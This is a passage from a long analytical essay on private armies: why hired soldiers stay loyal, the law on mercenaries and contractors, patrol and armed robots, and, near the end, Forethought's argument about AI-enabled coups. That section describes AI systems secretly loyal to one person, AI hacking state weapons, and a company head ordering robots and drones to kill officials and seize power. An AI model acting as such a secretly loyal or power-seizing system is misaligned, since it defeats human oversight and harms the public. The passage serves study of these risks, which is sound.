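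Shared guilt can make it dangerous to change sides. During the revolt against Carthage, the general Hamilcar Barca began to release prisoners and offer them pardons. The rebel leaders Mathos and Spendius feared that their own men would accept, so they had the army torture and kill Gisco and about 700 other captives, after which few of the men could hope for mercy. Soldiers who commit crimes for a ruler have a similar reason to stay loyal, because they could be put on trial if he falls. But in Capozza's model, a reputation for savagery helps a group of plotters only up to a point, beyond which people are too afraid to join them.

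Belief in a cause can lead men to take risks they would not take for any wage, as it did for many of Ukraine's volunteers in 2014. A private funder cannot easily create that belief, and men who hold it are loyal to the cause, so they may refuse orders that conflict with it.

Controlling supplies works on both soldiers who care only about money and those who believe in their cause, but it works slowly. An army without fuel and ammunition has to stop eventually, but a unit with enough for a day or two can still seize a palace or a headquarters. Wagner captured Rostov even though it relied on the defence ministry for shells. Employers can also control hired soldiers by commanding them directly. *Mercenaries in 14th-century Europe* contrasts Italian cities, which commonly contracted out whole campaigns, with monarchies like France, which put hired men under national commanders.

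### Are hired soldiers less loyal?

P. W. Singer points out in *Corporate Warriors* (2003) that a modern military company can abandon a contract that becomes too dangerous or unprofitable, and that an employee who quits usually doesn't face a deserter's punishment. Sean McFate, a former contractor, argues in *The Modern Mercenary* (2014) that people who sell force have a commercial interest in more war. Deborah Avant puts more weight on the buyer, arguing in *The Market for Force* (2005) that states with capable institutions can often manage private companies, while weak states have the most to gain from hired force but are least able to control it.

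Singer's worry about quitting seems well founded, and the mercenaries who fled the Seychelles on an Air India flight are an extreme example. But soldiers in their own countries' forces, not hired foreigners, carried out nearly all modern military coups. This comparison is unfair by itself, because almost every country has an army and few give foreigners a chance to seize power. Machiavelli unintentionally offers a better one in *The Prince*, where he praises Hannibal, whose mixed army of many nations never rebelled during years of war abroad, and criticises Scipio, whose Roman troops mutinied in Spain. He attributes the difference to Hannibal's cruelty and Scipio's kindness, though ancient accounts of the mutiny also mention overdue pay.

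In 1995 Sierra Leone's military government hired Executive Outcomes, a South African company, which drove rebels away from the capital and the diamond fields. The company's men did not turn on the government's leader, but they did nothing to save him when his deputy deposed him in January 1996. They kept working for his successors, although the government was often behind with their pay. A peace agreement required them to leave, and they were gone by early 1997. That May, soldiers from the country's own army overthrew the elected president and invited the rebels to join them in government.

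## What the law forbids

Executive Outcomes closed about two years after it left Sierra Leone. In 1998, South Africa had passed a law that made the company's kind of work illegal without government approval. Few countries have gone that far. Most forbid only some kinds of private force, often because lawmakers wrote the rule to address a single scandal.

### The Anti-Pinkerton Act

The US Congress passed the Anti-Pinkerton Act as part of a spending bill on 5 August 1892, a month after the battle at Homestead, and made it permanent in March 1893. As worded in the U.S. Code (2010), the act bars the federal government and the District of Columbia from employing anyone who works for the Pinkerton agency "or similar organization". It restricts only government hiring, so companies could still hire Pinkertons wherever state law allowed it.

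Officials then spent decades arguing about the word "similar". The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress and rules on disputes over federal contracts, long took it to cover any firm that did detective work, even if the government only wanted watchmen. GAO's *Individual Employed by Pinkerton Detective Agency May Not Be Employed by Government* (1976) recommended that the Air Force cancel a guard contract for this reason.

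A federal appeals court rejected that reading a year later, in Weinberger v. Equifax. The plaintiff objected to the government's use of Equifax, the credit-reporting company, to investigate applicants for federal jobs. The court held, in an opinion by Judge Gee (1977), that the Act covered only organisations offering "quasi-military" armed forces for hire, as the Pinkertons had in 1892. The GAO accepted this, and told a senator in 1980 that a guard company did not become such a force merely because it also employed detectives.

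The Act came up again during the Iraq war, when Brian Scott protested two planned contracts for armed guards there. One required the contractor to "repel and control" destructive activity aimed at a base, according to Government Executive's *GAO* (2006). Scott argued that this meant combat. GAO rejected his protest in *Brian X. Scott* (2006) because it considered the work guarding and protection. If armed men defending a base in a war zone are not quasi-military, few contracts seem likely to break the law, though Erik Prince's plan for the Afghan war might have led to one that did.

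### Limits on private buyers in the United States

Other American laws do apply to private buyers. The Byrnes Act of 1936 made it a federal crime to move people across state lines to interfere with peaceful picketing, and it now also covers interference with union organising by force or threats. Prosecutors have to prove that the men were brought in for that purpose, and an employer can always say that they were there to guard property. In 1937 a Connecticut jury acquitted James Rand, head of the typewriter company Remington Rand, and Pearl Bergoff, a professional strikebreaker, who had been charged under the act after they brought men from New York to a factory on strike.

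States can also ban private armies, as the Supreme Court confirmed in Presser v. Illinois (1886). Herman Presser belonged to an armed society that German socialist workers in Chicago had founded partly to protect themselves from the police and employers' guards. In 1879 he rode through the city with a sword at the head of about 400 men carrying rifles. Illinois law barred groups other than the state militia and federal troops from parading with arms without the governor's permission, and a court fined Presser $10. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction, partly because it thought the Second Amendment, which protects the right to bear arms, restrained only the federal government. It has since abandoned that part of its reasoning, but in 2008 it repeated that the amendment does not prevent bans on private paramilitary organisations.

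Lawyers at Georgetown University have counted 29 states with laws against private military units. Prosecutions are rare, but the laws have been useful in civil cases. After the far-right rally in Charlottesville, Virginia, in 2017, the city sued several armed groups, which agreed not to come back as organised armed units. Companies can still employ licensed guards, so an American billionaire can have a large armed security staff, but in many states he can't legally drill it as a military unit.

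The Neutrality Act, first passed in 1794, makes it a crime to organise, finance or join a military expedition from American soil against a country with which the United States is at peace. The maximum sentence is three years. A jury convicted Christian Emmanuel Sanon of this offence, among others, in the Haitian case. Cherno Njie, a Texas property developer, also pleaded guilty to it after financing an attempted coup in Gambia in December 2014. He had expected to lead the country afterwards, and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison. But the government decides when to use the Act, and it prosecuted nobody for the CIA's invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961.

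### Contractors abroad

American criminal law mostly does not apply abroad, so Congress had to extend it to contractors. The Military Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Act of 2000 let federal courts try serious crimes by civilians working for the Defense Department overseas. In 2004 Congress added other agencies' contractors, but only if their work supported the Defense Department's mission. The guards convicted over Nisour Square worked for the State Department and argued that the Act did not apply to them. An appeals court rejected that argument in 2017 because protecting diplomats had helped the military effort in Iraq. The court's reasoning would be much weaker for a guard at an embassy in a country where American forces have no mission. Members of Congress have introduced several bills since 2007 to cover all federal contractors, but none has become law.

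Jurisdiction does not guarantee prosecution. On Christmas Eve 2006, Andrew Moonen, an off-duty Blackwater guard who had been drinking, shot and killed a bodyguard of Iraq's vice-president in Baghdad. Blackwater flew him home and dismissed him. The Justice Department investigated for almost four years, then declined to charge him.

The gap is wider for Americans who work for foreign governments, because the 2000 Act does not cover them. If an American employed by Vectus killed a civilian in Haiti, prosecutors would probably have to use a narrower law, such as the one on war crimes, and first prove that the fight against the gangs is legally an armed conflict.

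### Who counts as a mercenary

The usual international definition comes from Article 47 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and has 175 parties. Someone is a mercenary only if he meets all six conditions in the table. The table shows how they apply to a Russian volunteer who fought for Wagner at Bakhmut and an American Blackwater guard in Baghdad.

| Condition | Wagner volunteer, 2023 | Blackwater guard, 2007 |
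|---|---|---|
| Specially recruited to fight in an armed conflict | Met | Doubtful: hired to protect diplomats |
| Takes a direct part in the fighting | Met | Disputed |
| Mainly wants private gain, and a party promises him much more than its own soldiers of similar rank | Doubtful: about 240,000 roubles a month, against at least 195,000 in the army | Much higher pay, but motive hard to prove |
| Neither a citizen of a party to the conflict nor a resident of territory it controls | Not met: Russian | Not met: American |
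| Not a member of a party's armed forces | Disputed: the state armed and paid Wagner | Met |
| Not sent by an outside state on official duty as a member of its armed forces | Met | Met |

Nationality alone clears both men. Blackwater also hired Chileans and Colombians, who could not use that defence but could still say they had come to guard people, not to fight. The historian Geoffrey Best joked that a mercenary who could not get himself out of this definition deserved to be shot, along with his lawyer. The Colombian peace research institute Indepaz (2025) thinks employees of military companies can count as mercenaries, since they are outsiders who work mainly for money. That describes many of them reasonably well, but a court would need all six conditions to be met.

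A man who does meet the definition of a mercenary loses the right to be treated as a lawful combatant or a prisoner of war, so his captors can try him for killings that a soldier could lawfully commit. Article 47 does not make being a mercenary a crime, and it applies only to wars between states and a few struggles for self-determination. The United States never ratified the protocol.

Governments have used the label "mercenary" against people it clearly does not cover. In June 2022 a court in Russian-occupied Donetsk sentenced two Britons and a Moroccan to death, partly for being mercenaries, although all three were serving in Ukraine's regular forces. Russia released them in a prisoner exchange that September.

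### The African and UN conventions

Two other treaties do make mercenary activity a crime. African governments adopted one, the OAU Convention, in July 1977, a year after Angola tried 13 captured mercenaries, most of them British, and shot four. The African Court's *List of Countries Which Have Signed, Ratified/Acceded to the OAU Convention* (2017) shows 32 of 55 states as parties. *Chart of Ratifications*, from the South African university press PULP, gave the same total in 2021.

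The Organization of African Unity's convention drops the requirement of unusually high pay and lets companies, officials and states be guilty. But the organization wrote it with men like Bob Denard in mind. The crime is using armed violence against another state's stability or territory, or against a people's self-determination, so a president who hires foreigners to fight his own rebels does not obviously commit it. The convention also obliges members to forbid the recruitment and financing of mercenaries on their territory, which could be read more strictly, but governments have not read it that way.

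The UN General Assembly adopted a wider convention in 1989, but it didn't get the 22 ratifications it needed to take effect until 2001. The UN's official register of the treaty, *Convention internationale contre le recrutement, l'utilisation, le financement et l'instruction de mercenaires*, lists 38 parties. The newest is Côte d'Ivoire, which joined in January 2025. None of the five permanent members of the Security Council is a party.

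The 1989 convention makes it an offence to recruit, use, finance or train mercenaries, so it can apply to a backer who never fights. It also adds a second definition of a mercenary, for peacetime plots to overthrow a government. This definition still requires the recruit to be a foreigner motivated mainly by significant private gain, but it doesn't require comparing his pay with a soldier's. Simon Mann's men would probably have met it, although Equatorial Guinea, their target, didn't join the convention until 2019. The Seychelles, which Mike Hoare attacked in 1981, was the first country to join.

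For wars, the convention still counted fighters as mercenaries only if their pay was unusually high. Cuba told the United Nations that this test was pointless because any payment should be enough, and that it would keep using its own broader law.

Mali shows that joining the conventions can have little effect. It belongs to both, and a Wagner fighter there before 2025 came close to meeting the UN definition of a mercenary: a foreigner, hired to fight, earning far more than a Malian soldier. He was also not on official duty for Russia, if Wagner was private as Moscow claimed. Mali's government called the men instructors and kept using them. When the Russian defence ministry's Africa Corps took over, its men had a much stronger argument that they were on official duty. The Central African Republic, where Wagner is strongest, has joined neither convention.

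Colombia is joining the UN convention because so many of its veterans fight abroad. President Gustavo Petro signed the law approving the treaty on 17 March, and the UN Working Group on the use of mercenaries (2026), a panel of experts, welcomed the law and urged the Constitutional Court to review it quickly. In September the foreign ministry formally asked Russia and Ukraine to stop enlisting Colombians, according to El Espectador's *Gobierno solicitó a Rusia y Ucrania detener el reclutamiento de colombianos* (2026). The treaty would do little to stop that enlistment, because a foreigner who joins either country's regular armed forces is not a mercenary under its definition.

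African governments are also revising their 1977 convention on mercenaries. ISS Africa, a research institute, reports that the African Union's security council asked in December 2023 for the revision to be sped up. The institute links the revision to the open use of Wagner and Africa Corps. Some of the governments that hired these forces would have to ratify a stricter text.

### Rules for companies

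After the invasion of Iraq, Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross worked with 16 other governments, including those of the United States, Britain, China and Iraq, to produce the Montreux Document of September 2008. Nearly 60 states now support it, but Russia does not.

The first part of the document sets out obligations that states already had. A government that hires a company still has to obey the laws of war, for example, and it can't put contractors in charge of a prisoner-of-war camp. The second part recommends about 70 good practices. Governments should check a company's record, make sure its staff know the law, control its weapons and settle which courts can try its employees. The document is not legally binding, so a government that ignores these recommendations breaks no law, and the obligations in the first part bind it only through existing treaties and customary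 rules. This is probably why countries that disagree about whether such companies should exist could all support it.

The industry followed with its own code of conduct in 2010. Companies that sign it promise to screen and train their guards, to report incidents, and to use firearms only in self-defence, in defence of others or to prevent a serious crime that threatens life. An association in Geneva, run by companies, governments and civil society groups, has certified and monitored its members since 2013 and can suspend or expel them. Expelled companies can lose business, because some governments hire only members. Swiss law goes further by requiring security companies that work abroad from Switzerland to sign the code and forbidding them to take a direct part in fighting. Wagner had no reason to follow these rules, because its clients did not require certification.

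The UN has been discussing firmer rules since 2010, when the Human Rights Council set up a group of governments to consider them. The Council's *Report of the open-ended intergovernmental working group* records that a binding treaty was one of the options. Western governments had voted against creating the group, and it never agreed on a treaty. A second group started in 2017 to draft rules "without prejudging the nature thereof" (UN Human Rights Council, 2022), which means that governments can negotiate the text without deciding whether it will bind them.

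The second group's drafts have advanced slowly. Governments discussed a revised fourth draft in April 2025, according to the code's association, ICoCA (2025), and a revised fifth at their seventh session. *Weapons, Private Military and Security Companies, and International Law* (Mosidze, 2025) finds the fifth draft's controls on weapons too weak to stop them spreading through such companies. Privacy International's *PI's recommendations to amend draft instrument on private military and security companies* criticizes the draft instrument for largely ignoring surveillance, which has become a core part of what many of these companies sell. Another draft could fix both gaps, but getting the governments that buy or export the most force to accept a binding text will be much harder.

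### South Africa and Russia

South Africa's 1998 law avoids most of the problems with Article 47. It forbids anyone to fight in an armed conflict for private gain, regardless of nationality or pay, and requires government approval for other military help, including training, advice, recruitment and finance. It applies to South Africans anywhere in the world. Mark Thatcher pleaded guilty under this law over the plot in Equatorial Guinea and received a fine of three million rand (about $500,000) and a suspended prison sentence.

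The 1998 law helped to close a well-known company with an office in Pretoria, but it worked less well on ordinary recruits. Many people with the company's skills found employers elsewhere. Thousands of South Africans are thought to have worked as guards in Iraq, mostly without approval. Parliament passed a stricter law in 2006, but the government did not bring it into force. In 2007 a court in Pretoria acquitted eight men accused of joining Mann's plot. South African trainers and pilots went on to work in Puntland and Mozambique.

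Russia's criminal code also bans recruiting, financing and using mercenaries, and Russian law has never recognised private military companies. The authorities enforce the ban when they choose to. In 2013 a company called the Slavonic Corps sent more than 250 Russians to Syria, where they lost their first serious battle and went home. The FSB arrested two of the organisers, and a St Petersburg court sentenced each to three years in prison. Dmitry Utkin, who had served in the same expedition, became Wagner's first commander in 2014.

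In July 2023, after Wagner's mutiny, Putin told Kommersant that the group did not exist, because Russia had no law on private military organisations. Two weeks earlier he had said that the state fully funded it. Russia's government wanted to choose which of its citizens fought abroad, unlike South Africa's, which wanted fewer to do so. Keeping Wagner illegal made it easier for Russia to deny involvement in Wagner's wars, and it also left Prigozhin without legal protection once the Kremlin turned against him.

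### Bans or licences

Supporters of regulation argue that bans fail because governments and companies will buy armed protection anyway. A ban drives away the firms with a reputation to protect and leaves the work to those without one. Waller wrote in *Accountability and private security contractors* (2007) that security companies themselves had long supported clear written rules, and that even critics of the Iraq war were coming to accept that the industry would stay. The companies have a commercial motive, since rules can keep out cheaper competitors, but this does not make them wrong. Licensed firms have records and addresses, and they have contracts that a government can take away.

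Opponents of licensing argue that it makes the trade respectable without making it safe. The government that issues a licence is often also the customer, as the State Department was with Blackwater, and may need the guards too much to punish them. Weak states, which hire the most dangerous kinds of force, are the least able to inspect a company or revoke its licence. Voluntary codes mainly attract companies that were already willing to follow rules.

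Licensing laws have been easier to enforce, mainly because prosecutors have less to prove. Under the mercenary treaties, they must show why a man fought and how his pay compared with a soldier's, and very few people seem to have been convicted on that basis. To enforce a licensing law, they need only show that the company had no permission. In 2010, for example, Blackwater agreed to pay $42 million to settle hundreds of alleged violations of export rules, including unlicensed exports of weapons and military training. Governments also made little use of mercenary law against Wagner. The United States and Britain froze its assets, and Britain also banned it as a terrorist organisation in September 2023.

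The most sensible approach seems to be that of South Africa and Switzerland, which ban fighting for profit but license guarding and training. But it depends on officials who can tell fighting from guarding and training, and who are willing to check. The US State Department, for example, licensed Vectus to work in Haiti but does not oversee what it does there.

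## Robots and drones that private buyers can get

Lawmakers wrote nearly all the rules on private force with human fighters in mind, but private buyers can now get machines as well. In late 2026, almost any company can get a robot that patrols its site and sends back video, but manufacturers sell armed robots almost entirely to governments. Small drones and their parts are cheap and widely available, and armed groups have learned to turn them into weapons.

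### Patrol robots

The best-known patrol robot is Spot, a four-legged machine the size of a large dog, made by the American company Boston Dynamics. Many of its newest customers run the data centres that house AI companies' computers. Angelo (2026), in *Robot dogs priced at $300,000 a piece*, gives prices of $175,000 to $300,000, depending on the equipment, and reports the company's estimate that a robot pays for itself within two years. Data centre operators also want the robots to map buildings and look for leaks, so some of that saving presumably comes from work guards never did.

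Asylon, a Pennsylvania company, adds cameras and radios to the robot dog Spot and sells the result as DroneDog. According to Electrek's *THEY TOOK R JOBS*, the basic Spot costs $74,500, and a DroneDog with its charging kennel costs well over $150,000, not counting the people who monitor it. Asylon says its robot dogs have completed more than 250,000 missions and walked more than 150,000 miles, an average of about 0.6 miles per mission.

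In October 2026 Asylon announced a five-year, $17 million contract with Securitas, one of the world's largest guard companies. The contract covers 26 robot dogs and flying drones for one American infrastructure operator, according to *This $17 Million Robot Security Deal Might Be The Biggest Ever* (Koetsier, 2026). The market is still tiny, though this may well be its biggest deal yet. Asylon has just over 50 robots in use across the United States, while Securitas employs more than 300,000 people.

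Asylon's robots also need a lot of staff. Its chief executive, Damon Henry, told Koetsier (*Biggest robot security deal ever?*, 2026) that analysts in a control centre watch the machines day and night and respond to alarms. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Asylon employs 100 people, or about two per robot, though many of them must be engineers and salespeople. In December the US Air Force gave Asylon an 18-month contract to develop a system in which one person supervises at least five robots inspecting aircraft, so that ratio probably isn't routine yet. Asylon Robotics (2026) called the contract "multi-million-dollar", but Nexithon Technologies' *The Air Force Bought a Dispatcher, Not a Humanoid* (2026) gives its value as $1,999,698.

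Human-shaped robots are much further from guard work. In October the Chinese company Unitree released a video of a "bodyguard" robot, the H2-X, about 1.8 metres tall and 155 pounds. In the video the robot does flips, dents a car door and scares off an actor holding a knife. It also knocks a child-sized dummy hard onto the pavement to get it out of the way of a slow car. Landymore (2026) notes in *Unitree Unveils Fearsome Bodyguard Robot* that Unitree has not given a price or explained whether the robot acted on its own, followed a script or had a human operator.

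### What a robot guard costs

Staffing a guard post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 guards working 40 hours each, before holidays and sick leave. American guards typically earn a little under $20 an hour. If taxes, insurance and the guard company's margin bring the client's cost to $25 an hour, the post costs about $218,000 a year.

The robot's cost depends mostly on how many machines one remote operator can watch. If a $150,000 robot lasts five years and its yearly upkeep costs 15 percent of its price, it costs $52,500 a year. At $30 an hour, round-the-clock cover by an operator would cost about $262,000 a year.

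| Robots per operator | Yearly cost per robot | Compared with a guard post at $218,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $315,000 | 44 percent more |
| 2 | $184,000 | 16 percent less |
| 5 | $105,000 | 52 percent less |

These are assumptions, not quoted prices, but they can be compared with the actual cost of the Securitas contract, which is about $131,000 per machine per year, including some human staff. That works out at $15 an hour, day and night, far less than a guard costs.

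However, the robot does less for the money. Henry talked about running a robot on 30 missions a day. At 0.6 miles each and a walking pace of three miles an hour, it would patrol for about six hours a day and spend the rest charging or waiting. It also can't deal with an intruder, so the client may still need a guard on site. A robot saves money at a site that can go from two guards to one, but it may just be an extra cost at a site with a single guard.

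Boston Dynamics' two-year estimate therefore looks optimistic for its most expensive robots. Under the same assumptions, with five robots per operator, a $300,000 machine would take about two and a half years to pay for itself even if it replaced a whole post. Electrek's writer doubted that most building sites lose enough to theft to justify a DroneDog. Its main competition may be ordinary cameras, which are far cheaper and, like the robot, need somebody to watch them.

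### Armed robots for governments

Skyborne Technologies, an Australian company, makes a four-legged robot that can carry a 12-gauge shotgun or a 40 mm grenade launcher. The robot's software helps to recognise targets, but according to Skyborne Technologies (2025), a single user operates it with a handheld controller, so it is remotely operated rather than autonomous.

The US military is paying $6.5 million for 14 of the robots and 28 weapon modules, according to the company announcement in HeliOps. That is about $464,000 per robot, though the price includes training and two years of maintenance. After the Army tested the system's safety, the Pentagon cleared it for trials by special operations units, with live-fire training planned for October 2026. The clearance does not show that the robot is useful in combat. The head of Ghost Robotics, another maker of robot dogs, told Janes that the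 US military still had no formal requirement for such machines. Skyborne's reusable shotgun drone may find buyers sooner. Udinmwen (2026), in *US military opens door to shotgun-bearing Australian Cerberus MI attack drone*, reports that federal agencies can now buy it without a special exception.

Foundation, a San Francisco company, wants to arm its humanoid robot, the Phantom. It has at least $18 million in US military contracts for research, logistics and manufacturing, according to eWeek's *San Francisco Startup Pitches Armed Humanoid Robots to Trump Administration* (2026). In trials in Ukraine, unarmed Phantoms have moved supplies and mapped the insides of buildings. Foundation leases them to businesses for about $100,000 a year, and military customers buy them for a similar price. Foundation's chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, expects to begin testing armed Phantoms in 2027, according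 to Politis' *Humanoid Combat Robots Could Deploy as Soon as 2027*. He argues that armed humanoids could be more precise than bombs and so spare civilians and buildings. This is a reasonable hope, since the robots can enter a room, but Foundation has not yet demonstrated such precision with an armed Phantom.

Some leading roboticists doubt that humanoids are close to being useful outside controlled settings. Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that made the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argued in a September 2025 essay that humanoids lack the sense of touch that skilled handwork requires. He also advised people to stay at least three metres away from a full-sized walking robot, because it can badly injure them if it falls. Ken Goldberg of the University of California, Berkeley, wrote that year that robots have vastly less data to learn from than chatbots. Both men have founded companies that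 make other kinds of robots, and humanoids have improved since they wrote. But Digital Journal's *US government bans humanoid robots manufactured abroad* (2026) reports that most humanoids still work in confined places such as car factories and warehouses, which are much easier to operate in than a street full of frightened people.

### Cheap drones

Small drones are already a practical weapon for private groups. An FPV drone costs a few hundred dollars, and both Haiti's government contractors and Mexico's cartels use explosive ones. Pathak thinks that people using AI to arm consumer drones are a more immediate danger than armed humanoids. He sells humanoids, so this view suits his business, but the evidence supports it.

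Drones are easier for private buyers to get than explosives, which are tightly controlled almost everywhere, or good pilots, who are scarce. A cheap explosive drone is a poor guard because it can stay in the air only briefly and usually destroys itself when it attacks. A private buyer could use one to kill someone or damage a rival's property, but it wouldn't protect a mine from theft.

Private companies are starting to buy drones for defence. Aviation Week's *U.S. Commercial Firm Orders Drones To Defend Overseas Infrastructure* (2026) reports that an American company has ordered a $20 million counter-drone system for its oil and gas site in the Middle East.

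### What stops a private buyer

In the United States, civilians can't legally own machine guns made since May 1986, and they must register grenade launchers and explosive grenades with the federal government. A robot that fired several shots after a single command might count as a machine gun. Aviation law is stricter, and since 2018 it has banned flying an armed drone without permission from the Federal Aviation Administration, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation. Some states go further, and in Wisconsin flying one is a felony.

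Federal law has no similar ban on armed ground robots, and it doesn't treat flamethrowers as firearms. In 2024 an Ohio company, Throwflame, began selling the public a robot dog with a flamethrower on its back for $9,420.

An owner would still be responsible for what the machine did. In Katko v. Briney (1971), Iowa's Supreme Court upheld $30,000 in damages for a trespasser shot in the leg by a spring gun, a shotgun that the owners of an empty farmhouse had rigged to a bedroom door. The court held that owners can't use a device to inflict harm they would have no right to inflict in person. The owner of an autonomous gun guarding a warehouse at night would face much the same problem.

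American companies need a government licence to export armed robots and military drones, so Washington can refuse a sale to a private force abroad. It can also approve one, as it did when it licensed Vectus to work in Haiti.

The 2026 US ban on foreign-made humanoids applies only to new models. On 28 July the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must approve most electronic devices before anyone can sell them in the country, stopped approving new models of foreign-made mobile robots, including humanoids and robot dogs. According to the FCC (2026), people can keep the robots they own, shops can keep importing models it has already approved, and the federal government can buy any model. The Pentagon can also exempt particular robots. Unitree's bodyguard came out after the ban, so it will probably need an exemption before Americans can buy it. The FCC (2026) had already restricted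 most foreign-made drones and their critical components in December 2025, with an exception for toys. It has since proposed stopping imports of "military-grade" drones that it approved earlier, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

The government's stated reasons for the robot ban were spying, hacking and dependence on foreign suppliers. The ban was not meant to prevent private armies, and it does not stop a company from buying American robots.

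Some manufacturers have set their own limits. In 2022 six companies, led by Boston Dynamics and including Unitree, pledged not to put weapons on their general-purpose robots. Boston Dynamics' terms of sale also forbid customers to use Spot to harm or intimidate people, and those who do lose repairs and software updates. This is a serious penalty because Spot needs regular maintenance, but the company can impose it only if it learns of the misuse. The pledge also doesn't bind companies that didn't sign it. Mike LeBlanc, Foundation's co-founder, told NBC Bay Area that his competitors' reluctance had given his company "a clear path".

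A Massachusetts bill that Boston Dynamics supports would turn part of the pledge into law. It would ban making, selling or using robots and drones that carry weapons, with exceptions for the military and its contractors. It would apply to private owners and also limit how the police use robots. Legislators introduced it in 2023 and had to reintroduce it in 2025.

Much of the public argument about armed robots concerns only the police. Har and Lauer (2022), in *San Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’*, recall that American police first killed someone with a robot in 2016, when officers in Dallas used one to blow up a sniper after a standoff. San Francisco's supervisors voted in 2022 to let the police use robots this way, then reversed themselves a week later. Neither vote affected private guards. Guariglia (2026), in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones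 and Robots Must Do*, warns that Americans have no laws to protect them from armed police robots. This is slightly exaggerated, since North Dakota has banned lethal weapons on police drones since 2015, but it seems right for most states. Private owners generally face tighter restrictions than the police, who can get machine guns and explosives that civilians cannot.

### What guards still do

Robots can now do much of the routine work of watching a site. They walk or fly a set route, record video, detect body heat in the dark and investigate alarms. They don't get bored, and they can go first into a place where a guard might be attacked.

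People still have to interpret the video. A figure by a fence at 3 a.m. may be a burglar or an employee who has lost his pass, and Asylon pays analysts to tell the difference. People also have to detain intruders, give first aid and explain to the police what happened. Technicians have to repair the robots, sometimes in the rain at the far end of a port.

Holding ground is even harder for robots. A guard at a gate can check papers, turn away a lorry, argue with its driver and call for help if a crowd gathers. A robot dog can film all this, but a few determined people could push it over or cover its cameras with a blanket. Henry presents his robots as working alongside guards rather than replacing them. Koetsier reports that the robots' patrols at Mercedes-Benz Stadium in Atlanta have helped keep the human guards safe.

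## Whether AI-run forces would remove the need for loyal recruits

Asylon employs about two people for every robot it has in use, and the explosive drones in Haiti need pilots. A private buyer of machines today therefore swaps some guards for technicians and operators. Some researchers think much more capable AI could replace nearly all of these people too, letting one person command a force without having to win anyone's loyalty.

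### The argument

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the fullest case for this in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from a research institute that studies advanced AI. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Taking or holding power by force has always required many people to cooperate, including soldiers, officials and ordinary workers, and any of them can refuse.
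2. AI that outperforms human experts, with robots and drones to carry out its decisions, could do their work.
3. The people who build or command such systems could make them obey one person, either openly or in secret.
4. Access to the most capable AI may narrow to a few people, whom nobody else could then match.
5. A very small group, or even one person, could therefore seize a government without persuading a single soldier.

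Forethought thinks the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and leaders of the most advanced AI companies. A head of state already has an army to automate and a legal claim to command it, so he could press for machines that put his orders above the law. The head of an AI company has no army, but the state might build his company's AI into its weapons without knowing the AI was loyal to him. He might also use his AI to hack the state's weapons. All of this depends on the state having already deployed autonomous weapons on a large scale.

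*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) also discusses ordinary coups in which AI helps only with tasks such as planning, propaganda or hacking. Among the routes that rely on armed machines, only "self-built hard power" doesn't need the state to have deployed them first, and it is the closest to a private army. According to the interview, anyone who tried to build a private army today would need many people and a lot of time, and the government would notice and stop him. But in its imagined scenario, a company's AI automates AI research, then other office work, then physical work. The company replaces its own employees, makes years' worth of inventions in months, raises trillions of dollars, and builds factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive orders the robots to make an army of tiny drones,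 which disable or kill key officers and officials. He then declares himself head of state.

Even here, the private buyer is the head of a dominant AI company. The argument has little bearing on a mine owner or an exile with a few million dollars, who would have to buy his machines from someone else.

### How far the technology has come

"AI-Enabled Coups" explicitly assumes AI and robots far more capable than those of April 2025. It considers AI that surpasses top human experts at designing weapons, planning and hacking, and machines that can fully replace a soldier.

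AI has since made much of the imagined progress in software. It now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research, which is where the build-up begins. It has also become much better at finding weaknesses in software. In April 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, announced that it would deploy a new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity. Before anyone outside the company could use it, Anthropic briefed senior officials at several government agencies, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

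Robots have improved much less. People still control armed robot dogs remotely, and most humanoids work in factories and warehouses. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid cost $18 an hour to run in 2025 and that mass production could bring this below $1. At $1 an hour, a round-the-clock guard post would cost less than $9,000 a year, compared with about $218,000 for human guards. That would transform the business if robots could do a guard's job, but they can't yet. Automated research might speed up robotics too, so robots could improve faster than their progress since 2025 suggests.

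### What a buyer would still need

Even with better machines, a buyer would still need money, weapons and permission. The imagined company would need trillions of dollars before it could do without recruits. Someone would still have to supply chips, motors and explosives, and governments can block many of those sales. American law already forbids flying an armed drone without official permission, whether a person or a computer flies it.

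Drones do reduce the need for people. In Haiti, nearly 200 foreigners work with the government's Task Force, and CNN counted more than 2,000 drone strikes in about twenty months. That is only about one strike per foreigner every two months, but drones had killed at least 1,243 people by January 2026. A private force of 200 with rifles could hardly have killed that many in gang territory without heavy losses.

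This ratio leaves out the Haitian police in the Task Force and the police and soldiers who have to hold a street after a strike. Drones have greatly reduced the number of people needed to attack a gang but have done much less to reduce the number needed to keep it out.

Replacing soldiers with AI-run drones would change obedience the most. Drones aren't paid and have no relatives in the crowd, and no comrade can persuade them overnight to stop shooting, as happened in the Volynsky regiment in 1917. But the buyer would still have to trust the developers who trained the software, the technicians who maintain the drones, the firms that supply the parts, and everyone who can send an update or switch the drones off.

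The engineers running an AI force would be easier to pay than an army. A buyer who replaced 1,000 soldiers with ten engineers could pay each engineer a hundred times a soldier's wage for the same total. But an engineer has far more to gain by changing sides. A soldier thinking of revolt has to guess what his comrades will do, which often keeps him in line. An engineer who controls the updates may not need anyone to join him, and he could take the whole force with him. As with soldiers, a bigger prize and a better chance of success both raise the pay needed to keep an engineer loyal, perhaps by more than the buyer saved by replacing the soldiers.

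A buyer could require two or three people to approve each update, much as rulers have divided their armies. This would make betrayal harder, but any one of the approvers could also block an update the buyer wanted. The head of an AI company could go further and have AI do the engineers' work, while everyone else would depend on a supplier. This is why Forethought worries about heads of AI companies in particular.

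### The Pentagon and Anthropic

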